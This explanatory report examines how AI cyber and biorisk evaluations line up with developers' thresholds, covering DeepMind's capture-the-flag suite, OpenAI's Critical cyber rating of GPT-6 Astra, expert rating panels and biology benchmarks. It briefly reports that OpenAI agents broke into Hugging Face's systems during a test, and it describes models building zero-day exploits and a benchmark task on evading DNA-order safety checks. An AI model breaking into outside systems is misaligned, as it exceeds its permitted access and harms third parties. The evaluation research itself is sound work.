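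The test suite consisted of fifty "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to find a piece of text hidden in a computer system. They came from the private library of Pattern Labs, a company that develops such tests, so they were unlikely to be in a model's training data. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an experimental Google model, solved eleven of the fifty, with a limit of thirty commands per challenge.

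| Difficulty | Solved | Attempted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strawman (a check that the model follows instructions) | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Easy | 4 | 8 | 50% |
| Medium | 4 | 28 | 14% |
| Hard | 1 | 12 | 8% |

The model often got command syntax wrong, fell back on generic strategies or kept trying small variations of failed approaches. Rodriguez and colleagues judged that it couldn't give attackers breakthrough capabilities. Google has since released much stronger models, so the scores are of little use for judging current risk, but the suite's design is still worth examining.

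The researchers also reported success rates for four skill groups. The model solved 40% of the challenges on operational security (avoiding detection and hiding who is responsible), 30% on malware development, 11.11% on reconnaissance and 6.25% on exploiting vulnerabilities. They don't give the number of challenges in each group. If every challenge belongs to exactly one group and the percentages are exact, only one set of whole numbers gives the total of 11 solved out of 50: 6 of 15, 3 of 10, 1 of 9 and 1 of 16.

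Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI shows significant potential in evasion and other stages that earlier tests had neglected. The figures can't establish this because they don't show how the easy and hard challenges were divided among the groups. All ten of the strawman and easy challenges could have been in operational security. The model solved six of those ten, so it could have reached 40% in that group without solving anything harder. This is an extreme case, but it fits every published total. A content matrix with skills in rows and difficulty in columns would show whether this happened. The groups are also so small that one more success would double the rate for exploiting vulnerabilities.

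### Gaps in the suite

DeepMind's basket of seven attack types includes phishing and denial of service, in which an attacker floods a system with traffic until it stops working. Neither is among the 32 techniques listed as representative of the suite's coverage. Some of the challenges may involve unlisted techniques, but none of the four groups of skills is about deceiving people.

The framework's third step is to write new tests for each bottleneck, but the researchers selected theirs from an existing library. Silver and Kenney's warning about retrofitting NAEP's levels to a test built for another purpose applies here. A library of hacking puzzles probably has many problems that end with finding a hidden piece of text, and it is harder to write such a problem about persuading an employee to open an attachment.

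The proposed tests would also measure how long a model takes, how often it succeeds and how much expertise its user needs. The only numerical results from Gemini are success rates, and a heat map illustrates the possible cost reductions. But a 14% success rate on medium challenges isn't enough to work out how much money an attacker would save. A model that fails most of the time may save or waste a week of an expert's time, depending on how quickly it fails and how easily the expert can spot the failures.

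### An illustrative index

Rodriguez and colleagues publish enough data for a rough comparison by stage. The table below uses the experts' cost estimates as the threat model's shares, rescaled to total 100% because the published averages add up to slightly more. For the suite, it uses the number of techniques listed in each stage. Neither set of figures was meant for Porter's index, so the result is only an illustration.

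| Stage | What the attacker does | Share of attack cost | Listed techniques | Share of techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target | 19.1% | 5 | 15.6% |
| Weaponization | Prepares the malicious code | 35.8% | 4 | 12.5% |
| Delivery | Gets the code to the target | 8.3% | 4 | 12.5% |
| Exploitation | Uses a weakness to break in | 9.8% | 8 | 25.0% |
| Installation | Establishes a lasting foothold | 3.2% | 3 | 9.4% |
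| Command and control | Directs the compromised machines | 6.4% | 4 | 12.5% |
| Actions on objectives | Steals data or causes damage | 17.5% | 4 | 12.5% |

The index is .68, and weaponization accounts for .23 of the .32 shortfall. Exploitation has about two and a half times as many techniques as its share of the cost would justify. These are counts of techniques rather than challenges, and the suite could contain ten challenges on one technique and only one on another.

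The comparison can also be made with the inferred numbers of challenges, which have to be matched with the stages by hand, for instance by treating operational security as installation plus command and control, and vulnerability exploitation as delivery plus exploitation. That makes five rows instead of seven, and the index is .66, almost the same as before. But the largest excess is now in operational security, which has 30% of the challenges and under 10% of the cost. The final stage has no challenges of its own, although some of the simulated network attacks probably include it.

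One of these choices is doubtful, because the group for exploiting vulnerabilities includes developing exploits, which arguably belongs under weaponization. Combining weaponization, delivery and exploitation into one row avoids the problem. It also raises the index from .66 to .80, though the suite is unchanged.

### How high should the index be?

The figures for state tests are much lower. Porter and colleagues report that tests in mathematics had an average alignment index of .30 with their own state's standards in grade 4 and .26 in grade 8. In English, the averages were .19 and .18. A literacy educator's online notes on Polikoff, Porter and Smithson's *How well aligned are state assessments of student achievement with state content standards?* (2011) give typical values of .2 to .3 across nineteen states.

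Two documents have more ways to differ when they are compared using finer categories. The school figures come from a matrix with over a thousand cells, while the illustrations above use five or seven, so the figures don't show that DeepMind's suite matches its threat model twice as well as a school test matches its standards.

Suppose a standard spreads its emphasis evenly over 100 cells, and a test has forty items, each of which falls in one cell. Even if all forty items are in different cells, the index can't exceed .40, because sixty cells remain empty. If the test makers choose the cells at random, so that the test is a fair sample of the standard, the expected index is about .33. It rises to about .81 if the standard has only ten cells, or if it has 100 cells and the test has 400 items. Real analysts may place an item in several cells, which would raise the score of a short test, but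 the index would still tend to be lower when a test has few items relative to the number of cells.

A school test could therefore have a low index because it is short or because it matches the standards poorly. Combining several grades helps to separate these explanations. When Porter and colleagues did this, the average index for mathematics rose to .43. Some of that increase may be due to the larger number of items, and some to tests that cover a topic a year earlier or later than the standards do. But there was also evidence of real mismatch, because a test's index with another state's standards was not much lower than with its own. That is hard to explain if the test's makers had worked closely from their own state's standards.

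The content of the tests supports the same conclusion. Polikoff, Porter and Smithson found that 80% of the mathematics items required only recall or routine procedures, and 7% required higher-order skills, according to NORC's *Development and Implementation of a STEM K-12 Indicator on State Assessment Policies*. Polikoff's *Common Core State Standards Assessments* (2014) adds that the tests of that period took their content from predictable parts of the standards and left large areas untested.

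*Estimating Critical Values for Strength of Alignment Among Curriculum, Assessments, and Instruction* (Fulmer, 2011) pointed out that there were no established criteria for how high an alignment index must be to be meaningful, and used simulations to work out critical values. A critical value is one that chance alone would rarely exceed. If analysts fill two matrices at random many times and only 5% of the resulting indices are above .5, for example, then .5 is a critical value for matrices of that size with that many items. Critical values change with the matrix size and the number of items, so a cut-off from mathematics tests can't simply be used for a cyber suite.

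*Refining Methods for Estimating Critical Values for an Alignment Index* (2013) called that first attempt "limited in several ways" and extended the simulations. *Tests of alignment among assessment, standards, and instruction* (Fulmer and Polikoff, 2014) explored regression as another way to test whether a match or mismatch is statistically significant. But significance is a low standard for an AI developer, because a suite could match the threat model much better than chance and still omit the stage on which the safety case depends.

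It is also uncertain whether the index measures what its users think it does. Traynor (2014), in *Examining Alignment Indices' Validity as Measures of Test Content Representativeness*, compared a coarse version of the index with test results from eleven states. If teachers follow the standards, pupils should do better on items that match them. In grade 8, Traynor found no significant relationship between how well items matched the standards and how difficult they were. That could be because teachers don't follow the standards, so the result doesn't prove the index wrong. Traynor recommended checking whether independent panels, trained by different people, get the same results. The mapping of DeepMind's suite onto attack stages needs that check too, since a single reclassification moved the illustrative index by .14.

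### Too many tests of one stage

The index falls when evaluators add tests to a stage that already has plenty. In the invented example, adding eight routine tasks on studying the target would lower the index from .45 to .39, even though no tasks would be removed.

That penalty makes sense for a school test that produces a single total, because extra questions on one topic give it more weight and leave less time for the others. The same problem arises when an AI developer averages the results of all its tasks. But if the developer reports each stage separately, extra tasks make the estimate for that stage more precise without harming the others. It then makes sense to compare the number of tasks in each cell with the number needed to support a conclusion, and not to deduct points for extra tasks.

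### Missing an indispensable stage

Suppose an attack has seven stages of equal weight, and a suite covers six evenly but leaves out the seventh. The index is 6/7, or .86, a high value. If an attacker can't succeed without the seventh stage, a model could get full marks on the suite and still be unable to carry out the attack. The developer would have no evidence for claiming that the model is above the threshold.

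Suppose another suite tests only the seventh stage, but thoroughly. Its index is 1/7, or .14, yet a model that fails all of its tests is probably below the threshold for carrying out the attack alone. This suite supports a more useful conclusion than the other one, despite its much lower index. Porter designed the index for school subjects, not for a sequence of necessary steps.

### Weighting the cells, and who decides

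One remedy is to give more weight to stages that hold attackers back. DeepMind's cost shares already do this in a rough way, since weaponization counts for eleven times as much as installation. An evaluator could also apply weights to the shortages only:

1 − Σ wᵢ max(0, xᵢ − yᵢ) / Σ wᵢ xᵢ

where xᵢ is the threat model's share, yᵢ is the suite's, and wᵢ is the weight for the cell. With equal weights, this is the same as Porter's index. If adaptive hiding gets a weight of 3 in the invented example and every other cell gets 1, the score drops from .45 to .25.

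But cost is an imperfect measure of how much a stage holds an attacker back. Installation takes only 3.2% of an average attack's resources in the experts' estimates, so a suite weighted by cost could omit it with almost no penalty. Installation may well take few resources for a Google security expert, but a novice might find it impossible or might pay someone else to do it. The weights therefore depend on which attackers the threat model describes. DeepMind's experts also estimated the minimum resources a sophisticated adversary would need, which could supply a second set of weights.

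A few unusual attacks can also change the weights. Excluding SolarWinds lowered the average cost of the final stage from $525,000 to $16,500, and the stage's share of the total from 17.6% to 11%. In major data breaches, the bottlenecks were spread more evenly than in other attacks. A separate matrix for each type of attack would be safer than one average.

The DeepMind benchmark also includes weights based on how often techniques occur in practice. These help defenders anticipate what they are likely to face this year. They are less suitable for a capability threshold, especially if the counts come from people's current use of AI, because people use AI mostly for things it can already do. A stage that no current model can manage would then get a low weight, even if its difficulty is the main thing preventing serious attacks.

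The developer shouldn't choose the weights alone, since it could raise its score by giving most weight to whatever its suite tests. Security specialists who know how attacks fail, ideally including some from outside the company, could set the weights before seeing the suite. They would have to revise the weights as AI makes some stages easier. Rodriguez and colleagues plan for such changes by updating their basket of attacks. Publishing the old and new weights together would show whether a better score came from a better suite or from the new weights.

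Evaluators need a rule about indispensable stages however they weight the scores, because a high score on one stage can still make up for a gap in another. They could require a minimum number of sufficiently demanding tasks for each indispensable stage and report the weakest stage next to the index. The invented suite would fail this requirement because it has no adaptive tasks on staying hidden.

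## Expert panels and OpenAI's Critical cyber decision

Even when evaluators choose and weight their tasks carefully, someone has to decide whether the results meet the threshold's wording. OpenAI made that decision about GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026. The company published many of Astra's test results but very little about how its experts used them to decide.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

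On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It cited internal evaluations from the previous few days and "expert assessments", but did not name the tests or describe the experts.

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can respond to the automated test results by finding that a model has crossed a threshold, finding that it hasn't, or recommending a deep dive. "Cannot rule out" isn't one of the options. OpenAI in effect chose the deep dive and tightened security while it waited. The choice had practical consequences because OpenAI's rule for a Critical cyber model is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

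OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, still described the evidence as preliminary. By then the company had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, partly because other OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, during a test. It was also holding back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August under new security requirements. OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical on 1 September and published the system card on 3 September.

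### The definition, clause by clause

A model reaches Critical by meeting either of two conditions, one about zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and the other about whole attacks. The table lists the clauses of these conditions beside the evidence in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), some of which comes from Irregular, a company that tests models' offensive cyber abilities.

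| Clause | Published evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "tool-augmented" | Astra had debuggers, web access and up to 64 subagents | Little |
| 1. "functional zero-day exploits" | Working exploits for a browser and an operating-system kernel | Little |
| 1. "of all severity levels" | Both exploits were severe | Whether a model must cover every level or only the worst |
| 1. "many hardened real-world critical systems" | The browser, the kernel and Irregular's tests on real products | The meaning of "many", "hardened" and "critical" |
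| 1. "without human intervention" | Experts supervised only for safety and validation | Whether a follow-up request counts |
| 2. "end-to-end novel strategies" | Astra solved nine of Irregular's ten long attack scenarios at least once | Whether the strategies were novel |
| 2. "against hardened targets" | Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target | Whether partly hardened targets count |
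| 2. "only a high level desired goal" | The browser and kernel tests began with a prompt stating the goal | How specific a goal may be |

Astra's best-known score, 100% on ExploitBench, has little to do with either condition. ExploitBench is a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a description of each flaw and the patch that fixed it, so it doesn't have to discover the flaws itself. OpenAI also suspects that Astra had seen some of the material in training. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different flaw from 2024 and succeeded with that.

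OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. OpenAI had designed the test around known flaws, but Astra used two previously unknown ones in its solutions, which is better evidence for the zero-day clause.

The browser and kernel tests come closest to the first condition. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and some standard tools, and were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer its research. Astra broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then found that the browser build they had tested lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its exploit, which took 12 more hours. In the kernel test, Astra took control of the kernel within 12 hours. A strict reader could count the request to adapt the browser exploit as human intervention, because people had noticed that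 the first result wasn't good enough, while a more generous reader would call it a second task. OpenAI doesn't say which reading it used.

"Many" is harder to satisfy. On FrontierCyber, Irregular's test of real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included zero-day attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but it solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI describes its own browser and kernel as hardened, while Irregular found no success against anything "fully hardened", so the two organisations may be using different standards. A long list of flaws wouldn't be enough either if they were all in one system. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*, OpenAI said in November that GPT-6 Cyber, a later model, had helped develop exploits for 588 previously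 unknown flaws, all in the Linux kernel.

The word "critical" is just as vague. The framework's description of the risk mentions military and industrial systems and OpenAI's own infrastructure. A browser is critical in that billions of people depend on it, but attacking one isn't the same as attacking a power station.

In its public summary of the verdict, OpenAI closely paraphrased the threshold but left out severity levels and didn't say which of the two conditions Astra met. The evidence for working zero-day exploits is strong, but the evidence for "many hardened" systems is much weaker. Treating Astra as Critical was still the sensible choice, but readers can't tell whether OpenAI did so because it thought Astra met every clause or as a precaution because it was unsure.

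### What OpenAI published about its experts

OpenAI calls the browser and kernel tests "expert-led", which describes who ran them. The experts kept the tests safe, checked the exploits and spotted the missing protections. They could do all of this without judging whether the results match the definition of Critical.

OpenAI says these experts were its own staff. It doesn't say how many there were, what questions they answered, whether they answered separately, or whether any disagreed with the verdict. The "expert assessments" of 7 August may or may not have been the same work. The framework allows the Safety Advisory Group to seek independent expert opinions, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the group did so for Astra's cyber rating.

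The same system card has more detail on biology. OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts to help set provisional passing scores for three new tests, and had surveyed 20 for two older ones. It acknowledges that setting the new scores was difficult, but reports only the score it chose for each test, such as 0.75 on a composite scale, and not the range of answers. A score of 0.75 would be much better supported if all 14 experts had chosen it than if seven had chosen 0.60 and seven had chosen 0.90. In its account of the cyber tests, OpenAI gives no passing scores.

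### The UK's simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out whole attacks on simulated company networks, called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it.

The Last Ones tests the "end-to-end" part of OpenAI's second condition, because the model has to link many steps. It doesn't test the "hardened" part, because the network is weakly defended, and it barely tests the "novel" part, because AISI planted a route for the attacker to find. A simulated network also can't show that a model can find zero-day flaws in many real systems, which the first condition requires.

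AISI's harder range, Zero Energy, covers more of the definition. It has stronger security and no planted attack route, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The model must take administrative control of the research part of a fictional company's network. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs and GPT-6 Astra in all eleven that it finished. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

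This is good evidence on novelty. AISI saw the models form hypotheses, design experiments and build their own tools, which no earlier range had prompted them to do. The evidence on the other clauses is more mixed:

- The attack wasn't fully end-to-end, because a router error let the models reach internal services without first breaking in from outside, though they still had no passwords.
- The network had automated protection on its computers but no security team to respond. AISI had also switched off one of Windows' main defences for technical reasons, and the software patches dated from before September.
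- The models received only a goal, but a narrow one, which was to recover a scrambled copy of one administrator's password. "Steal the company's research" would have left more for them to work out.

GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all eleven runs, but its true success rate could plausibly be as low as 76%, since 0.76^11 is about 5%. More runs would make the estimate more precise, but only for this network. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, the deputy technology chief of the National Cyber Security Centre, which advised on the range, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

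AISI published the Zero Energy results three months after OpenAI's decision, so they can't have been among the reasons for it. But they give the decision some independent support under the second condition, where OpenAI had less evidence of its own.

### The Angoff method

Educators have a routine for turning expert opinion into a cut score. Organisers choose raters who know both the subject and the candidates, such as teachers for a school test or working nurses for a nursing exam. The raters usually try the test themselves, then discuss the target description until they agree on what a borderline candidate is like.

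In the Angoff method, named after the American testing specialist William Angoff, each rater then goes through the items alone and estimates the probability that a borderline candidate would get each one right. The sum of a rater's estimates is the score that rater expects from a borderline candidate, and the average of these sums is the panel's cut score. The organisers show the raters how their estimates compare, and often how real candidates did on each item. After a discussion, the raters rate the items again, still alone, and they don't have to agree.

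In this example, three raters apply the method to five cyber tasks while imagining a model that only just reaches Critical. The tasks and ratings are invented.

| Task | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit a known browser flaw | .95 | .90 | .85 | .90 |
| Find an unknown flaw in a small program | .90 | .80 | .70 | .80 |
| Find and exploit an unknown flaw in a hardened browser | .60 | .50 | .10 | .40 |
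| Do the same for a hardened kernel | .50 | .40 | .30 | .40 |
| Take over a hardened network | .40 | .30 | .20 | .30 |
| Total | 3.35 | 2.90 | 2.15 | 2.80 |

The first-round cut score is 2.8 tasks out of five. The raters disagree most about the browser. In the discussion, the raters learn that Rater C assumed the public version with all its protections, while the others pictured a test build. They agree to use the public version and rate the task again at .40, .40 and .25. The totals become 3.15, 2.80 and 2.30, and the cut score falls only slightly, to 2.75, but the raters have discovered that the task description was ambiguous, just as OpenAI's experts discovered a problem with Astra's first browser target.

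However, a single total doesn't suit the definition of Critical. A model that took over the hardened network and failed everything else would score one out of five, even though it might meet the second condition. Another model could score three by completing the two easy tasks and the browser task, which don't amount to "many" hardened systems. The panel would do better to set a separate standard for each condition.

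### How far raters agree

Experts don't necessarily understand the scale they are using. *How Item Writers Understand Depth of Knowledge* (Wyse and Viger, 2011) studied people who wrote items for a Midwestern state's alternate assessments, which are for pupils whose disabilities prevent them from taking the ordinary tests. Many understood the main features of Webb's demand levels, but some struggled to explain what depth of knowledge means or had misconceptions about it. The writers' ratings were not fully consistent with those of committees of educators, and the differences varied by subject and type of test.

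AI evaluators should expect at least as much trouble, since they have no equivalent of Webb's worked examples for words like "hardened". Task writers also shouldn't be the only raters, because they know how a task is supposed to be solved and may think it tests more than it does.

A simple percentage can exaggerate agreement. Suppose two raters each label 80% of targets "hardened". If they did so at random, they would still agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of them. If they actually agree on 84%, they have achieved only half of the possible improvement over chance:

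(0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

This figure, called Cohen's kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Experts can also agree and be wrong. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. AISI was wrong, though few people could have known the range better. Because the prediction was clear enough to be proved wrong, others can use it to judge how much to trust AISI's next one.

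### Structured estimates of AI risk

A few researchers have used formal panels to estimate AI risks. In a 2025 pilot study, Malcolm Murray and others asked experts to use information from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, to estimate probabilities in a model of cyber risk. They found the approach promising but in need of improvement. Murray and others at SaferAI later built nine models of cyber attacks, using estimates from a human panel and from "simulated experts" played by language models. Simulated experts cost little and are always available, but copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that their estimates are right.

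Murray's panels estimated how much a given benchmark score should change the risk of harm, whereas OpenAI had to decide whether some results fitted a description. A panel could answer both questions, but it should keep the answers separate. Otherwise, an expert who thinks that an attack on browsers would cause little damage might mark down a model that has plainly broken into a browser.

### What a panel should record

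A panel that rates AI tasks against a threshold could borrow most of the Angoff routine. Its record should contain:

- the exact edition of the threshold, and how the panel reads each clause, settled before anyone sees the results;
- each rater's field, employer and financial ties to AI developers;
- for every task, the clause it tests, its demand level, and whether a pass or a failure would support a conclusion;
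- the ratings from both rounds, with the reasons for large changes;
- the verdict on each clause, the number of raters on each side, and the dissenters' reasons.

To use invented numbers, such a record for Astra might have shown that eleven of twelve raters thought the model worked without human intervention, but only five thought it had beaten "many" hardened systems. Readers would then know which clause was in doubt, and OpenAI would know what to test next.

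The panel also has to decide in advance how to combine its votes. Suppose three raters judge a condition with two clauses. The first rater thinks the model meets both clauses, the second thinks it meets only the first, and the third thinks it meets only the second. Each clause passes by two votes to one, but a vote on the whole condition fails by two to one, so a panel that chose its voting rule after seeing these judgments could choose the verdict.

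### Objections to panels

Few people know enough about both AI and cyber attacks to serve on a panel, but a small panel can still be useful. In the Angoff example, the second-round totals have a standard deviation of about 0.43, so the average of three raters has a standard error of 0.25 tasks. Twelve raters with the same spread would halve the standard error. More raters can't correct a blind spot they all share, so a panel of eight that includes professional network defenders may be better than a panel of twelve exploit developers.

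OpenAI has a good reason for some of its secrecy. It withheld the names of the products that Astra attacked because some may still be unpatched. Raters could see those details under a confidentiality agreement, and the panel could publish its votes and reasons without them. OpenAI accepted similar terms in November, when it let four outside organisations assess its work from inside the company. Under its terms with one of them, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be removed from Apollo's reports. It can't ask for cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions.

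Conflicts of interest are harder to remove. OpenAI's employees may lose money if a rating delays a product, and outside testers may want to be hired again. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts, cooling-off periods and resolving disputes, all of which a rating panel could adopt. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but complained that they lack the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. The first assessments concentrate on alignment and safeguards, so they don't provide an outside check on capability ratings.

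The most serious difficulty is that nobody has seen a borderline Critical model. A teacher can picture a borderline pupil by recalling hundreds of real ones, but an AI rater has to imagine a system that may never exist. Real models on either side of the threshold can help. OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical because it could find flaws and pieces of exploits but couldn't carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. Astra was rated Critical. On ExploitGym, which asks models to turn known flaws into working attacks, GPT-5.6 Cyber, rated High, scored 32.1% and Astra scored 42.4%, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*. If both ratings are right and the test is relevant, a borderline model would probably score between the two.

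But those ratings are OpenAI's own, so a panel that accepted them would only repeat the company's judgment. The organisers could instead remove the models' names from the test-run records, shuffle the records, and ask raters to judge each run against each clause. Examiners do something similar when they set standards from whole samples of pupils' work. The raters would be judging what a model did, which is much easier than guessing what an imaginary model would do, and they might put the boundary somewhere other than between Sol and Astra.

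## Biological tests compared with "meaningful assistance to novices"

Evaluators cannot ask a novice to make a biological weapon, so developers rely on substitutes, mostly questions and computer tasks that a model attempts without a novice. Their thresholds, however, describe what a person could do with the model's help. The tasks therefore match the thresholds less closely than they do for cyber attack, where evaluators can test a model on a simulated network.

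### Three versions of the novice threshold

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a threshold for help given to people with little training or few resources. The table paraphrases OpenAI's April 2025 framework, Google's September 2025 framework, and the wording Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4 in 2025. The Anthropic wording comes from *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI.

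| Developer | Who gets help | How much | To do what | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them | Create known biological or chemical threats | Unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 |
| Anthropic | People or groups with basic technical backgrounds | Significant help | Create or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deploy them | Not stated in the threshold |
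| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Uplift in reference scenarios | Cause additional expected harm on a severe scale | Not stated in the threshold |

Uplift is the increase in a person's success at a task when given an AI system, compared with a stated baseline such as internet search.

The three thresholds need different tests. OpenAI's covers only creating a threat, while Anthropic's also covers deploying it, so a model that helped with production but not release could reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching Anthropic's. However, the harm OpenAI associates with its threshold is more frequent terror attacks, which do require release. Google's wording concerns people's resources, not their training. A trained biologist with no money could count under Google's threshold but not the other two, while the reverse could be true of a rich amateur.

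### OpenAI's threshold, part by part

OpenAI's wording is the most specific of the three, and a test writer would still have to settle five points.

A "basic relevant technical background" might mean a school biology course, a chemistry degree or a year as a laboratory technician. The technician may need no help with steps that the chemistry graduate couldn't do alone, so a result for one group may not apply to the other.

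"Enables" is harder to interpret. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the wording doesn't settle whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or 100% of them. If a million people have the background, the first reading means a hundred people and the second means all million. The two readings also need different tests. If the true rate were 0.01%, a trial with 100 participants would have a 99% chance of producing no successes, since 0.9999^100 is about 0.99. For a 95% chance of at least one success, researchers would need about 30,000 participants. Nobody will run that trial, so a developer that adopts the more cautious 0.01% reading has to argue from other evidence.

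"Meaningful" could refer to a ratio or a difference between success rates. A rise from 1% to 3% triples the number of people who succeed but adds only two in every hundred, while a rise from 40% to 60% adds twenty, though the ratio is only 1.5. Using a ratio caused a problem in Anthropic's trial on planning how to acquire a weapon. Ho and Berg point out that Anthropic set a level of concern at five times an internet baseline of 25%, or 125%. Either scores could exceed 100% or no result could have reached that level, and readers couldn't tell which because Anthropic hadn't published the range of scores.

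"Known biological or chemical threats" doesn't specify whether help with the easiest known threat is enough to reach the threshold. It also covers two sciences that OpenAI doesn't test equally. OpenAI says in a footnote to its framework that it will prioritize biological evaluations, because biological threats can be more severe, and use the results as indicators for the whole category. A model that was strong in chemistry but weak in biology could therefore reach the threshold as written without the tests detecting it.

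The 2021 baseline is the best-drafted part because comparison with a fixed date shows gradual growth. If novices succeed at some harmless stand-in task 5% of the time with 2021 tools, and each new model adds four percentage points, no model looks much more helpful than the one before it. But after five models the success rate is 25%, five times the 2021 figure. The drawback is that a trial held in 2026 can't quite recreate 2021 conditions. Researchers can block chatbots and AI-written search results, but participants may already have learned from them.

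### Six public suites

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) dates from 2024 and is now mainly of historical interest. Its multiple-choice questions are a proxy for hazardous knowledge, and its designers also intended it to test whether developers could make models "unlearn" such knowledge. Many of the questions reminded Ho and Berg of a science quiz.

LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, tests whether a model would be a useful assistant in ordinary biology research. In one part, the model must find errors that the question writers put into published laboratory procedures. Ho and Berg doubt that this measures much about misuse, because an attacker could read the correct procedure.

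They rate the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, more highly. Its questions are about faults in practical virology work and draw on tacit knowledge that specialists rarely write down. The test's writers tried to use only questions whose answers aren't on the internet.

The Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark (B3) starts from a threat model rather than a subject area. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) describes how ten biosecurity experts divided a bacterial attack into nine categories, 27 elements and 117 tasks. Seven experts and eight people without biological training then wrote 2,991 questions that an attacker might ask, and the researchers cut these to 1,361. A later paper in the series (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot of the finished benchmark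 in which experts rated a model's long answers.

The two newest suites test models as agents with software tools. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) has three tasks: designing pieces of DNA for assembly, designing DNA orders that suppliers' safety checks would miss, and programming a laboratory robot. In *DRYLAB-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents propose changes to biological molecules, and the researchers score each proposal against other scientists' existing laboratory measurements, so nobody has to build anything dangerous.

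| Suite | Size and format | Human comparison | Results | What its makers claim to cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | 1,273 biology questions, multiple choice | Models have passed the experts | 74.6%, or 78.5% with agent tools, on biology and chemistry | A proxy for hazardous knowledge |
| LAB-Bench | More than 2,400 questions, multiple choice | Biologists | Largely saturated by mid-2025 | Practical research skills |
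| VCT | 322 questions, often with images | Virologists averaged 22.1% in their own specialities | Models above the experts by mid-2025 | Troubleshooting in virology |
| B3 | 1,010 open-ended prompts | None; 15 experts rated the answers | Pilot on one unnamed model | Technical and operational parts of a bacterial attack |
| ABC-Bench | Three agent tasks with up to ten variants each | Biologists averaged 33%, 22% and 20% | Perfect scores on two tasks | Some steps of a longer pathway |
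| DRYLAB-Bench | 30 design scenarios | None | 23.5% of designs in the riskiest tenth, with tools | High-risk biological design |

The WMDP result comes from *BioVeil MATRIX* (Provatas, Self and colleagues, 2026), which tested one biomedical model alone and then as an agent. The agent scored 3.9 points higher. It corrected nearly half of the model's errors, or about 12% of all the questions, so it must have given wrong answers to roughly 8% that the model alone had got right. Tools changed which knowledge the system could use by more than the net gain shows.

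ABC-Bench's human scores also partly reflect programming skill, which complicates the finding that all eight models beat the median expert. Liu and colleagues recruited people with a doctorate or similar experience, gave them up to five hours per task, and forbade them to use AI. Between nine and thirteen people attempted each task. Some made mistakes in biology, and others made mistakes in programming. An expert who could have done the same work at the bench may therefore have scored low because of the code.

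Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every version of the task on avoiding safety checks, the one most directly connected with misuse. The refusals are a good sign for the models' safeguards, but they provide no evidence about whether the models could do the task. Developers can test versions of their own models that don't refuse, but outside researchers usually can't.

Random choice among the measured changes gives a rough baseline for DRYLAB-Bench, landing in the riskiest tenth 10% of the time. The 15 models did so 21.4% of the time on their first try, and 23.5% after several rounds with specialised software. Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the software, but the models also had more chances to revise. The researchers ran a version with extra rounds and no software to separate the two effects, but found the results too noisy to rely on. The study also had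 no human comparison, so it doesn't show how a person using the same software would have done.

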